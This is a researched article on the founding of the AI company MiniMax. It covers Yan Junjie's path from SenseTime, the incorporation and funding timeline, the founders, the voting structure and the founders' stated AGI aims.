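# The founding of MiniMax and Yan Junjie's path from SenseTime

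## Yan Junjie at SenseTime and his turn to general-purpose AI

MiniMax is an artificial-intelligence company in Shanghai that builds large models for text, video, images and sound. It sells other businesses access to these models and runs its own consumer apps. It had about 500 employees in late 2026, according to *下跌周期中的MinMax*, a 钛媒体 article about a podcast interview with MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie. Yan, a computer-vision researcher born in 1989, worked for more than six years at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, before leaving to start MiniMax at the end of 2021.

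### What SenseTime sold

SenseTime sells software that interprets images. In Yan's last year there, it grouped its markets into smart city, smart business, smart life and smart auto (SenseTime, 2021). One of its best-known products was face recognition, in which a program compares a face captured by a camera with stored ones.

Engineers call a program of this kind task-specific AI because it does one job. Suppose a bottling plant wants its cameras to spot cracked glass. Engineers collect thousands of pictures of bottles, pay people to mark the cracks, train a model on the marked pictures and install it. If the next customer is a city that wants to find cars parked in bus lanes, very little of that work helps. The engineers have to start again with new pictures and a new model, so the total cost grows with every customer. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2021) complained in *INTERN*, a paper from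 SenseTime and three partner institutions, that the field was building "thousands of models for thousands of tasks". Yan is one of the paper's 27 authors.

A foundation model moves most of the expense to the start. The developer trains one large model on broad data, and the plant and the city both use it, each describing what to look for or supplying a few examples. The second customer costs much less to serve than under the old method. But someone has to pay for the large model before it has any customers, and a specialist system may still do better at the task it was built for.

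Turing Post, an AI newsletter, wrote in a 2026 profile of MiniMax that SenseTime's vision models became projects, then products, then maintenance work. Yan ran part of this work, so he was well placed to see this happen.

### His career there

Yan received a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Southeast University in June 2010 and a doctorate in AI from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in July 2015, according to the company biography on MiniMax's *Management Team* page. He entered Southeast University in 2006, according to *了不起的豫商丨让中国人工智能在全球赛道实现突围*, a Henan Daily profile by 程 and 王 (2026), and some accounts mistake this for the year he graduated. As a student he seems to have had modest plans. He told friends he hoped to write Java software for IBM at about 280,000 yuan a year, according to local reports repeated in Bloomberg's *Devoted gamer's fortune soars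 to US$2.4b on MiniMax IPO*.

He also did postdoctoral research at Tsinghua University. The biography gives no dates for it, but it probably overlapped with his time at SenseTime, since he spent more than six years there and only about six and a half years passed between his doctorate and the founding of MiniMax. 程 and 王 add that he first came to SenseTime as an intern while a doctoral student.

Yan rose to vice president and deputy head of SenseTime's research institute. He was also chief technology officer of the smart-city business, led a team of 700 people, and helped improve the company's face-recognition algorithms, according to KrASIA's *After DJI, SenseTime alumni emerge as a new draw for investors*.

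Part of Yan's job was building tools for other engineers. In July 2024 TMTPost's *"Killer AI Apps" Expected in Three Years, Says Founder of MiniMax* credited him with SenseTime's deep-learning toolchains, its underlying algorithms and its development of "general intelligence technologies". A toolchain is the software used to turn raw data into a working product. It organises the labelled examples, spreads the training over many processors, tests the resulting model and adapts it to the customer's hardware. TMTPost does not name the tools, so it is hard to judge how much of them was Yan's work. MiniMax does appear to have reused them. An early employee told KrASIA that the company borrowed heavily from SenseTime and from Baidu, the search company where Yan had once been an intern, when it set up its technical teams, its evaluation methods and even its data labelling.

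### A program that follows one object

MiniMax credits Yan with about 200 academic papers. One of them, *SiamRPN++* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018), shows what his group did well. It covers tracking a single object through a video. Yan is the last of its six authors, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher.

The user marks the object in the first frame. The program cuts out a small patch around it and, in each later frame, a larger patch where the object might now be. One neural network converts both patches into grids of numbers that describe what is in them (the "Siamese" in the name refers to this twin treatment). The program then slides the small grid across the large one and scores the match at every position. In symbols,

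f(z, x) = φ(z) * φ(x) + b

where z is the marked patch, x the search area, φ the network, * the sliding comparison and b a constant. A high score marks a likely position, and a further part of the network draws a box around the object there.

Earlier trackers of this type used shallow networks. Deeper networks had improved almost everything else in computer vision but brought no gain in these trackers, and Li and colleagues worked out why. Deep networks pad the edges of an image with blank values, which lets them detect where the edges are. Because the target was always in the middle of the search area during training, the network learned to favour the middle regardless of what the image contained. Li and colleagues fixed this by moving the target a random distance, up to 64 pixels, during training.

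On VOT2018, a standard tracking test scored from 0 to 1, a deep network trained without the random shifts scored 0.14. The finished system, which also had other improvements, scored 0.414, compared with 0.389 for the best earlier tracker. On another test, TrackingNet, its success score was 73.3%, compared with 63.8% for the next-best tracker in the comparison. It ran at 35 frames a second on one graphics card, but it lost its target more often than several competitors did. These were leading results at the end of 2018 and are now of historical interest.

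Training took twelve hours on eight graphics processors (GPUs). The program could follow a car, a dog or a face, but it could not identify which of them it was following. The progress came from finding and fixing a flaw in the design, a different way of improving from the one Yan says he had seen four years earlier.

### Baidu, Dota 2 and GPT-3

Yan traces his change of mind to three experiences. The first was a summer internship in 2014 at Baidu, which was then training speech-recognition systems on large clusters of GPUs. According to Turing Post, Yan was struck that errors fell along a smooth, predictable curve as data and computing power increased.

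Researchers now call such a regularity a scaling law. Invented numbers show how it works. Say a speech system trained on 1,000 hours of recordings gets 20% of words wrong, and every tenfold increase in data removes a fifth of the remaining errors. With 10,000 hours the error is 16%, and with 100,000 hours it is 12.8%. As a formula:

error = 20% × (hours ÷ 1,000)^−0.097

A laboratory can use the first few points on the curve to estimate how a much larger system will perform before paying to build it. But each further improvement takes far more data than the last. To halve the original 20%, this imaginary laboratory would need nearly 1,300 times as much data. Real scaling laws have the same general form, but they also cover increases in model size and computing power, and they hold only over the range tested.

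Yan inferred that increasing scale could improve accuracy. "Scaling Law was discovered around 2014 when we were doing speech recognition," he told the interviewer Luo Yonghao years later, in Turing Post's translation, adding that nobody in China had capitalised on it.

Who "we" were is less clear. According to Turing Post, Yan himself worked on speech. But according to 字母榜's *闫俊杰最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of the podcast interview he gave that autumn, he worked on images at Baidu's Institute of Deep Learning, where he could use a third of the company's GPUs at peak times. He and another intern took third place in that year's ImageNet challenge, the main contest in image recognition. The director of Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory discussed its speech work at length in a Y Combinator podcast (2017). Yan most likely learned of the speech results secondhand, from colleagues, and saw for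 himself what a large cluster could do with images.

The second experience came in 2019, when OpenAI beat world-class professionals at the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five fight over a map that neither side can see in full, so players must cooperate and guess what their opponents are doing. OpenAI used reinforcement learning: its program played a vast number of games, largely against copies of itself, and the training strengthened the choices that led to wins. The program could only play Dota 2, which made it as task-specific as a crack detector, but the training method might carry over to other problems. Yan, a devoted Dota 2 player, began to follow OpenAI that year, according to Bloomberg. Turing Post writes that he started to wonder where else reinforcement learning might scale.

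GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, went further because the same model could do different tasks without being retrained. A user could type a few English words with their French translations, add one more English word, and GPT-3 would usually translate it. It could also answer questions or write a short article. The GPT-3 paper "blew Yan's mind", as Turing Post puts it, and he concluded that many things could be built on a single foundation model.

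### What he published before the company existed

Yan recalled all of this in interviews after MiniMax had become a success, and a founder has good reason to see his past as leading directly to his company. Two papers from the autumn of 2021 provide a partial check on his account.

In October, *Supervision Exists Everywhere* (Li, Liang et al., 2021), with Yan again as last author, presented DeCLIP, a version of CLIP that needed less training data. CLIP was an OpenAI system that had learned to match pictures with captions from 400 million examples. Such a system can sort photographs into categories without labelled training pictures for them, because it compares each photograph with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". DeCLIP learned more from each example, for instance by also comparing different crops of the same picture and using captions from similar pictures. It classified 60.4% of ImageNet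 photographs correctly, 0.8 percentage points more than the comparable CLIP model, after training on about a seventh as much data.

The paper reports that making the model larger also worked well, but it mainly argues for using less data and computing. It says CLIP's storage and computing requirements were "not affordable for most laboratories and companies", and offers its method as an alternative to "scaling up data naively". A pure believer in scale would have framed this differently, although one working at a company with a limited budget might have written the same thing.

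The INTERN paper followed in November and is closer to the story Yan tells now. Shao and colleagues objected to training a new model for every new use. They cited GPT-3 as a sign of what general language models could do, noted that such models improved steadily with more data, larger networks and more computing, and wanted the same for vision. Their largest model had about a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Adapted with a tenth of the usual training examples, it averaged 84.4% on 20 image-classification tests, compared with 82.9% for CLIP with all the examples. The paper's present wording dates from a February 2022 revision, but in its announcement of 17 November 2021 SenseTime had already made the same case for one model that performs many tasks.

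Shortly before he left SenseTime, then, Yan was working on general models with people who had taken note of GPT-3. This is decent support for the last of his three episodes but does little to support the other two, since neither paper can show what he thought in 2014 or 2019. A 27-author paper is also weak evidence of any one author's convictions. The 2018 tracking paper, which used eight processors, looks more like the work of a good specialist than of someone already convinced of the value of scale, though people do not always get to publish what they believe in.

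The same papers show that general intelligence had a place at SenseTime and that Yan was one of the people working on it, although Turing Post writes that it "was not part of the plan" there. In the November announcement, Wang Xiaogang, SenseTime's head of research, presented INTERN as a major innovation within the trend towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of human intellectual tasks, and hoped that it would help the industry to apply AGI technology. TMTPost's description of Yan's duties also suggests that he worked on general intelligence. Some of the talk of AGI was surely fashion, and a model that only handles images is far from general intelligence.

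The company and its vice president do seem to have differed over whom the technology was for. SenseTime expected INTERN to cut the cost of serving its existing markets, and its announcement ends with the same four business lines. The uses it lists do not include a model that the public could talk to. In the 2026 podcast, as 字母榜 summarises it, Yan complained that computer vision and speech recognition in those years mainly served businesses and were still some way from the daily needs of ordinary people, which is consistent with SenseTime's list of markets. His complaint is narrower than Turing Post's, and he connects it with his grandfather's wish to write a memoir.

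## What counts as the founding of MiniMax

Articles about MiniMax usually date its founding to December 2021 or to 2022, and both dates are reasonable. The company took shape in steps between June 2021 and January 2022. The date depends on whether "founding" means registering a company, raising money for it or starting the work.

The best evidence for the order of events is the prospectus that MiniMax filed before its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026. It has a draft version, with information up to 15 December 2025, and a final version dated 31 December. Companies prepare prospectuses with lawyers and banks and can be liable for errors in them, so the prospectus is a better guide than interviews given years later, although the draft contains a few clear mistakes.

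### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2021 | Incorporation of the parent company in the Cayman Islands |
| 3 November 2021 | Incorporation of a research subsidiary in Shanghai |
| 18 November 2021 | Incorporation of a research subsidiary in Beijing |
| 2 December 2021 | Last share agreement of the angel round, the first sale of shares to outside investors |
| 27 December 2021 | Last payment from the angel investors |
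| January 2022 | Start of research |
| 29 March 2022 | Last share agreement of the second round |
| April 2022 | First text model, abab 1 |
| 28 January 2023 | Incorporation of Shanghai MiniMax, which went on to run apps and sell access to the models |

Chinese startups that want dollars from foreign investors often set up a parent company in the Cayman Islands. The investors buy shares in the parent, which owns the companies in China where people work. The parent can exist for months with no staff and almost no money. According to the draft, MiniMax did not begin research or record expenses until January 2022, half a year after the parent's incorporation. The June incorporation was therefore paperwork, though it shows that Yan was already planning a company.

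The preparations picked up in November. Besides the two research subsidiaries, four holding companies were set up in the British Virgin Islands on 23 November, according to MiniMax's list of definitions in the draft. The founders and employees later held shares through them. The last angel agreement followed nine days after the holding companies were set up, so this looks like preparation for investors.

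None of the group's main companies dates from December 2021, which is when Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* says the company was "set up". The date is most likely based on the angel funding and Yan's departure from SenseTime, both of which happened at the end of that year.

MiniMax itself gives 2022 as its founding year. The chapter of the draft that gives the June 2021 incorporation date also describes the company as "Founded in 2022 by a group of engineers". DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI firm MiniMax targets up to $539m in Hong Kong IPO* gives "early 2022". Both dates are consistent with research starting in January.

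The company may have had another reason to stress that month. The accounts in the listing document cover three full years from 1 January 2022, and the company takes care in the draft to establish that the business was active from the outset, including details of its spending in the first month.

The group had already trained several models by January 2023, when Shanghai MiniMax was incorporated. Someone searching Chinese company records could still take 2023 as the founding year, because this company's legal name, 上海稀宇科技, is "Shanghai" followed by the group's everyday Chinese name. The group needed the company for an internet licence that Chinese law bars businesses with more than 50% foreign ownership from holding. Yan and an employee, Pan Lin, owned the company on paper, and the group controlled it by contract until 2025.

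The choice of date matters somewhat for Yicai Global's headline about the "fastest AI firm to go public". MiniMax took just over four years to list if counted from December 2021, or four and a half if counted from the parent's incorporation. For most other purposes, "the turn of 2022" is accurate enough.

### Leaving SenseTime

Yan left SenseTime at the end of 2021, according to an article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The article is a weak source, but its date agrees with the length of service in his official biography. If the date is right, he was still a SenseTime vice president when he became the main owner of the new parent company, and he stayed at SenseTime for about six more months. On 17 November, SenseTime announced INTERN, the general vision model that Yan had worked on. MiniMax's Shanghai subsidiary had been incorporated two weeks earlier, and its Beijing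 subsidiary was incorporated the next day.

SenseTime listed its shares in Hong Kong in December 2021. The MEXC article emphasises this timing, presenting Yan as having left just before he could realise his wealth. That account needs some caution, because how much he gave up depends on what shares or options he had and whether he could keep them after leaving. He also had funding for MiniMax, with the last angel agreement in place by 2 December and all the money received by the 27th.

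### Who the founders were

Every account names Yan as a founder. When the parent company began, he owned 98.5% of it, and the other 1.5% belonged to someone MiniMax describes only as a former employee with no current connection to the company. That person can't be Yun Yeyi or Zhou Yucong, the colleagues whom various accounts name as co-founders, because both are still directors.

Of the two, Yun has the stronger claim to be called a founder. In the draft's history chapter, MiniMax twice calls her and Yan "our founders". But in the draft's definitions, it calls Yan "the founder" and Yun an executive director and chief operating officer, and it makes the same distinction in the biographies in its *Annual Report 2025*. Turing Post found that the company's website listed Yan as the only founder, while Yun's LinkedIn page listed her as a co-founder.

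She graduated from Johns Hopkins University in 2017 with a degree in electrical engineering and additional majors in economics and mathematics. That September she joined SenseTime as a manager of fundraising and strategic investment. A year later she became head of strategy and executive assistant to the chief executive, and from January 2021 she was director of innovative business. This experience was useful at MiniMax, which would need a great deal of investors' money before it had anything to sell. She was MiniMax's chief operating officer from December 2022 to March 2026 and is now president, responsible for products and sales.

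According to the annual report, Yun stayed at SenseTime until January 2022, so she seems to have joined MiniMax after the angel round, at about the time research started. She and Yan may have agreed on her role earlier, because Floating Sky, the company through which she now holds her shares, is one of the four holding companies of 23 November 2021. But it had a different name at first, and the draft does not establish that she owned it from the beginning.

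Some press accounts leave Yun out. Caproasia's *China AI Startup MiniMax Plans Hong Kong IPO in 2026 January* (2025) names the founders as Yan, Yang Bin and Zhou Yucong. Zhou studied mathematics and then computer science at Beihang University, worked on algorithms at SenseTime from April 2018 to July 2019, and spent the next two and a half years at Huawei. He joined MiniMax in March 2022 as a researcher on visual models and now leads that work. He has been an executive director since June 2025.

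Zhou joined before the first model was released, so "member of the founding team" would be a fair description, but the company was already nine months old and had closed its angel round. He has been the legal representative of Shanghai MiniMax since January 2023. A legal representative signs for a Chinese company and appears in the public register, which may be why some journalists took him for a founder.

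There is less evidence that Yang Bin was a founder. Caproasia names Yang, but MiniMax does not list Yang among its founders in the draft's history chapter or among its directors and senior managers in the annual report. According to the company's own documents, Yan founded MiniMax and Yun was its co-founder. "A group of engineers" presumably also includes early researchers such as Zhou.

### The first $81 million

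MiniMax raised $31.0 million in its angel round and another $50.0 million in the spring of 2022, in a round it calls "pre-A". Investors describe the price of such a deal by the value it puts on the whole company. The post-money valuation includes the new cash, so dividing the cash by it gives the share of the company that the new investors received:

angel round: 31.0 ÷ 200.0 = 15.5%

pre-A round: 50.0 ÷ 550.0 = 9.1%

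The owners from before the first round held 84.5% of the company after it. The second round cut every existing stake to 90.9% of its previous size, leaving those owners with about 77%. Investors had therefore paid $81 million for roughly 23%.

A share cost $1.69 in the angel round and $4.22 in the pre-A round, two and a half times as much, although the last agreements of the two rounds were less than four months apart. MiniMax attributes the increase mainly to the "potential launch" of products such as abab 1. The pre-A investors signed before that launch, so they were paying for a team and its plans more than for a business.

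MiniMax reported no revenue and an adjusted loss of $12.2 million for 2022. It still had total assets of $74.0 million at the end of December. Its official loss was much larger, $73.7 million, mainly because the accounts treat the investors' preferred shares as a liability. When the company's value rises, that liability grows, and the increase is recorded as a loss even though the company has spent no cash.

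#### miHoYo and the other early investors

The best-documented early backer is miHoYo, the Chinese video-game company behind *Genshin Impact*. In its draft prospectus, MiniMax dates miHoYo's first investment to 2011, before either company existed. The final prospectus corrects the year to 2021. MiniMax's only funding round that year was the angel round, so miHoYo must have been an angel investor.

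MiniMax discloses the total raised in each round but not the amount from each investor, so the size of miHoYo's first investment is unclear. It cannot have been more than the round's $31.0 million total. miHoYo invested more later and made its last payment in September 2024. By December 2025 it owned 17.9 million shares, or 6.4% of the company. Even at the angel price, the lowest of any round, those shares would have cost about $30 million, so miHoYo probably invested more than that in total.

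The sum was small for miHoYo, which made more than 16 billion yuan in profit in China in 2022. Its three founders decide on investments unanimously, according to the draft, so all of them must have agreed to this one. One of them, Liu Wei, joined MiniMax's board in April 2023. Another, Cai Haoyu, became close to Yan through their shared interest in games, according to the encyclopedia entry *Yan Junjie*. miHoYo also had a commercial interest, since it used MiniMax's models in its business in 2023.

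Yicai Global also lists Yunqi Capital, IDG, GL Ventures and Future Capital as early investors but does not specify which round each joined. GL Ventures is the early-stage arm of the investment firm Hillhouse. The draft gives few details about the other three. Future Capital held 1.3% of MiniMax in December 2025. Yunqi is not among the main investors that MiniMax describes, and every investor outside that group held 1.9% or less. The draft dates IDG's final payment to 30 May 2023 but its investment agreement to October 2023 or later, so at least one of those dates must be wrong.

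#### The investors who said no

Yan has said that raising money was hard. On the day of the listing, Bloomberg published an interview with him headlined "MiniMax Founder Was Once Dismissed as a Fraud by Big Tech". Turing Post reports that his first pitches, about building consumer products from scratch and working towards AGI, met scepticism and sometimes outright dismissal, and that he later called the meetings "painful".

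He seems to have used that word more broadly. In Bloomberg's *Devoted Gamer’s Fortune Soars to $3.5 Billion on MiniMax IPO* (2026), it describes the company's first three years, when rivals were building Chinese versions of ChatGPT and MiniMax was trying to build a single model for text, speech and video. Much of the pain therefore came after the first funding rounds had closed.

Some investors may well have turned Yan down, since in 2021 few people outside the field had used a large language model and he was known for computer vision. But the accounts do not name these investors, and a founder who has just become a billionaire has good reason to remember the people who doubted him. MiniMax was not short of money for long. Other investors valued it at $200 million before it had recorded any research, and at $550 million the following spring.

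Yan seems to think that the timing helped. According to MEXC, he has since said that the company could not have competed for funding if it had started later, when investors preferred star researchers and people from big technology companies. This is more convincing than the story of general disbelief. Although he had fewer believers at the end of 2021, he also had less competition.

### Three models before ChatGPT

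In January 2022 MiniMax had just over ten research staff. It spent a little more than $80,000 on research that month and about $18,000 on administration. The research money, less than $8,000 per researcher, covered pay, outside data processing and joint projects, so there was clearly no large training run in January. The adjusted loss for the year averaged about $1 million a month, so spending rose steeply after that.

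The company called its first text models abab. The draft describes three that it completed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022:

- abab 1 came out in April 2022, for use inside the company's own products.
- abab 2 finished training in June. It could answer questions and hold a conversation, and MiniMax credits it with some logical reasoning.
- abab 3 finished in October. It had more parameters and, according to the company, was much better at understanding language, writing text and keeping up a conversation over several turns.

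A fourth model, abab 4, was mainly meant to make the system faster and cheaper to run, though the draft gives no date for it. In October the company also released an experimental chat app.

These dates are good evidence that MiniMax was not a reaction to ChatGPT, because it had investors, staff and a working conversational model months before ChatGPT made such products famous. The dates are much weaker evidence of quality. MiniMax wrote the descriptions more than three years later, in a document meant to sell its shares, and gives no model sizes or test scores to support them. It also places abab 1 "among the earliest global leaders in accessible AI", which is exaggerated for a model released for internal use almost two years after OpenAI presented GPT-3.

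According to its accounts, MiniMax had no revenue and an adjusted loss of $12.2 million in 2022, so it must have trained these models, paid its staff and run its offices for not much more than that. The research effort was therefore serious but small, and most of the money from its first two rounds was still available.

### Ten votes a share

The founders would normally have lost control of the company by selling shares to pay for research. By July 2023, after another round of investment, Yan held about 46% and Yun about 5%. Together they had a bare majority, which they were likely to lose in the next sale of shares.

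That month the company created two classes of ordinary shares. Class B shares, which went to Yan and Yun, carry ten votes each. Class A shares carry one vote, as did the preferred shares that investors held before the listing. If a founder owns a fraction x of the company in ten-vote shares and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder's part of the vote is

v = 10x ÷ (1 + 9x)

With x at 46%, v is about 89%. The founder keeps more than half the votes until x falls to one eleventh, or about 9%. Yan's actual share of the votes was somewhat lower than the formula gives, because Yun's shares also carry ten votes each.

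By December 2025, companies under Yan's control had 28.3% of the shares and 74.9% of the votes. Yun's holding company had 2.5% of the shares and 6.7% of the votes. The preferred shares made up 61% of the company but carried only about 16% of the votes. Yan would have had more votes if he had not given up the ten-vote rights on 20.9 million shares that autumn, when they went into a trust for employees.

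According to the listing document, MiniMax's controlling shareholders are Yan and his holding companies. Yicai Global mistakenly calls Alibaba, miHoYo, IDG and Tencent the controlling shareholders. Alibaba, the largest of the four, owned 13.7% of the shares but had 3.6% of the votes.

Yan's control has limits. Before the listing, investors had special rights, including some to appoint directors and to make the company buy back their shares. Since then, every share has had one vote on five matters that MiniMax lists in the draft: changing the company's constitution, altering the rights of a class of shares, appointing or removing an independent director, replacing the auditors and winding up the company voluntarily. Yan can outvote all the other shareholders combined on ordinary business, including what to research and how much to spend on it.

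## What the founders meant by AGI and "Intelligence with Everyone"

Yan's voting power lets him decide what MiniMax researches, and he says the aim has been AGI from the start. The company's slogan, "Intelligence with Everyone", is about who should share in AGI. Most of what Yan and his colleagues have said about both ideas dates from 2026, so it is better evidence of how the company sees itself now than of what it believed in 2021.

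### A Turing test with pictures and sound

Mars Xue (2026), a MiniMax vice president, gave the most precise definition in a talk at the Shanghai Forum, a conference at Fudan University. Xue said the company defined AGI "from day one" as an agent that can pass "generalized Turing Tests".

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the original test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and tries to work out which is which. The machine passes if judges are right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Turing chose typed messages so that a machine would not fail because of its voice or appearance.

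MiniMax's version of Turing's test adds speech, singing, drawing and photographs, which Turing left out. Xue sorts these forms of communication into language, visual content and audio. A program limited to text would fail if the judge showed it a photograph of a broken bicycle and asked what was wrong with it, or asked to hear a tune. Xue says this is why MiniMax has built language, video and audio models from the beginning.

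Yan himself gave a less tidy account in the 2026 podcast. As 字母榜 summarises it, he said the founders did not know what form the eventual model would take. They started on every modality and planned to merge them once the technology was ready. He conceded that they would probably have made faster early progress with a single modality.

"Generalised Turing tests" is still a loose definition. Xue does not specify who the judges are, how long they get or what score counts as a pass. The test does not cover physical skill. It also measures how closely a program resembles a person, not how useful it is. A program that passes could be a poor accountant, and one that can keep a whole city's books could fail because it answers too quickly to seem human.

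OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks. Superintelligence usually means an intellect well beyond the best human minds, and Xue says building one is not MiniMax's mission.

The company does not keep to one definition, though. Xue also describes five levels of progress, based on the work AI can do: chatting, reasoning, acting as an agent, innovating and running a large organisation. These closely match a scale that OpenAI adopted in 2024, so they are unlikely to date from MiniMax's founding. In the podcast, Yan gave another criterion for AGI, which a convincing conversational AI might never meet: AI must be able to develop new theories, and scientific breakthroughs must depend mainly on it.

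Yan's pay now depends, at least in principle, on what counts as AGI. On 10 July 2026, after a steep fall in the share price, he told employees in a memo that he would take no salary "until the day we achieve AGI", according to *MiniMax CEO gives up salary as stock plunges 80% from peak* (Shen, 2026). The memo, as Shen quotes it, contains no test for whether AGI has been achieved. Giving up a salary costs Yan little, given his shareholding. He also made more expensive pledges of shares worth 4% of the company for long-serving staff and another 1% for a fund to support open-source developers. Together, these shares are roughly a sixth of the stake he controlled in December 2025.

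### The grandfather's memoir

Yan often explains the slogan with the story of his maternal grandfather, who wanted to write a memoir but could not type and struggled to organise decades of memories into prose. Yan thought AI should be able to help, but the technology at the time could not.

The story fits the company's aims well. Someone who can't type needs a program that can understand speech, write, and ask sensible questions about what happened next. The grandfather would recount his life while the program typed and helped with the structure, so the book would be joint work. Turing Post reads the "with" in the slogan as a promise of AI as a partner and not merely a tool.

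Yan and Xue use "with" somewhat differently. Xue talks of sharing intelligence, and the benefits of the company's growth, "with everyone", which means almost the same as "for everyone". Yan went further in the podcast, saying that AGI is too important to belong to one company, country or organisation, and that the users, developers and researchers who help models develop should share in what the models can do. On that reading, "with" is about who builds the technology and who has a right to it.

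The contrast between "with" and "for" exists only in English. The Chinese slogan, 每个人的智能, means roughly "everyone's intelligence", which is closest to Yan's point about ownership.

### From the definition to a business

Put together, the statements make an argument for a particular kind of company:

1. People communicate in text, sound and pictures, so AGI has to handle all of them.
2. A model that can do this is the real product, and the apps built on it are a thin layer.
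3. The company should therefore serve users directly, operate internationally and be led by technology.
4. The model must be cheap to run, because otherwise few people could afford to use it.

The third step consists of three principles that Yan says he and his colleagues set on their first day. He listed them in January 2026 in *MiniMax稀宇科技创始人闫俊杰接受《环球时报》独家专访*, after the Global Times reporter 杨 asked why MiniMax began with foundation models rather than applications. Yan answered that users are buying intelligence, whether it comes as a paragraph, a video or a voice.

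Xue compares the model to Coca-Cola, one of the few products that are the same everywhere. A model is easier to take abroad than a drink, which has to be shipped, because it can serve other countries in other languages over the internet. This supports MiniMax's principle of going international. Yan also argued for the principle on the grounds that AGI is bound to become infrastructure for all of humanity. MiniMax has kept to this principle better than to its others, and Xue says most of the company's revenue now comes from outside China.

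The case for serving users directly is weaker. If the model is the product, MiniMax could just as well sell access to other companies and let them deal with the public, rather than run a chat app itself. The founders' further reason for serving users directly was data.

Making AI cheap depends on engineering. MiniMax's M2 language model has 230 billion parameters but uses only about 10 billion for each piece of text, because its mixture-of-experts design sends the text through a few parts of the network. According to Turing Post, MiniMax's first attempts at this design failed repeatedly, and it had no usable version until late 2023. Yan told 杨 that M2 cost a tenth as much as its leading competitors.

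Yan argued in the podcast that low running costs also help with training. Each attempt in reinforcement learning requires running the model, which is called inference. A million dollars buys ten million attempts at ten cents each, or a hundred million at one cent each.

Low prices seem to widen access. Xue describes people who ran OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, on the most expensive models and got bills of $500 to $1,000 within three days. But investors' money, as well as good engineering, can keep prices low. In the first half of 2026 MiniMax had revenue of $116.6 million and an adjusted net loss of $293 million, and Yan did not say when it would make a profit.

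### Two explanations of the name

In January 2026 Yan said the company's name came from the minimax algorithm in game theory, a method of choosing the move whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a player can attack or defend and the opponent has two possible replies. The numbers are the points the player would lose:

| | Opponent goes left | Opponent goes right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
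| Attack | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Defend | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Attacking might cost nothing, but a clever opponent will go right and take eight points. Defending never costs more than six, so the minimax choice is to defend. In symbols, the player picks the move a that achieves

min over a of (max over b of L(a, b))

where b is the opponent's reply and L the loss.

This rule is cautious, but Yan had just left a vice presidency to start a company. He seems to have cared more about the sound of the word than about the rule. He told 杨 that real innovation always brings doubt and conflict, and that the name captured this tension. He also linked the name to the company's stock code, 0100, though the name predates the listing by several years.

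By November he had a simpler explanation, that "Mini" stood for lowering the cost of inference and "Max" for raising the upper limit of intelligence. In game theory, minimax means minimizing the maximum loss, so both halves of the word apply to one quantity rather than two. The newer explanation matches what MiniMax was selling in 2026 and is probably an afterthought.

### Do more users make better models?

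The early case for consumer apps was that they supply the right data. Yan has said that AGI must serve ordinary people, "including the elderly and children", and that consumers produce the varied, messy and creative material a general model needs. He argued that businesses push a model towards narrow, predictable tasks. This argument has some merit, since a model used only for insurance claims would get little other data.

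He has since played down the value of a large audience. According to Turing Post, he rejects the mobile internet's rule that more users make a better product, and regards the number of daily users as a poor guide to a model's intelligence. Xue says more bluntly that traffic is "no longer that relevant" in foundation models, where progress comes from research. A video app, by contrast, learns what people like from their viewing, which keeps them watching and produces more data.

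The two positions are partly compatible, since a model may learn a lot about how people talk from the first million conversations and little more from the next ten million. But the later view removes much of the reason to run consumer apps as a way to reach AGI. Neither Yan nor Xue offers a measurement, such as a comparison of models trained with and without app data, so it is hard to say how much the apps contributed.

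### From consumers to businesses

MiniMax described itself as "B2C first", putting consumers before business customers, and for several years its revenue reflected this. Its companion apps, Talkie and its Chinese counterpart Xingye, brought in more than 60% of its income in 2024, according to Reuters' *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026). Business customers accounted for 28.9% of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to the listing document.

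Their share rose to 63.4% in the first half of 2026. Yan then said that revenue in August was running at more than $800 million a year, with over 80% of it from businesses. That figure is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, not actual sales over a year.

Consumer revenue may have grown even though its share of the total fell. MiniMax earned about $7 million a month from consumers in the first half of 2026, and a fifth of August's revenue would be about $13 million. Business revenue grew much faster, from about $12 million a month to more than $53 million.

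MiniMax no longer puts consumers first in any ordinary sense, though Yan could say that it still serves users directly, since programmers who pay to use the model are users too. When the company's principles conflicted, it gave priority to being led by technology.

### Closed models, then open ones

MiniMax also came late to the view that outsiders should help build its models. It kept them closed until January 2025, when it published the weights of its MiniMax-01 family. Yan blames inexperience and says that, given a second chance, he "would have made it open source on day one."

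Yan's reasons for opening up MiniMax's models are mostly commercial. He thinks that models converge in quality faster than the communities around them do, and that a company outside first place has little choice but to open up. He compares this to Android, which relied on openness to spread while Apple could keep its phones closed. Opening up has brought in some outside work. According to Yan, developers produced about 300 models based on MiniMax's H3 video model within two weeks of its release. MiniMax publishes its models' weights but keeps its training infrastructure private.

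In the podcast, Yan promised to keep releasing models openly until AGI arrives. The time limit is odd because, if AGI is too important to belong to one company, openness would matter most once it arrives. He may have meant only "for as long as anyone can foresee", but he has not said what happens afterwards.

### Glow, Talkie and Xingye

The companion apps are the hardest test of the idea of serving everyone directly. Glow, the first of them, came out in October 2022 and let people in China create virtual characters and chat with them. Yan says MiniMax built it to see how well its models performed. That test suited a company with a Turing-test idea of AGI, because a companion succeeds by seeming like a person.

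The listing document gives Glow about 100,000 users at the end of 2022, while press reports gave it nearly five million by February 2023. The figures probably count different things, such as active users and registered accounts, though fifty-fold growth in two months is possible. Glow disappeared from Chinese app stores in March 2023. The authorities never gave a reason, but people in the industry suspected that sexually explicit material was the cause. Users had also complained of misogyny from both chatbots and other people.

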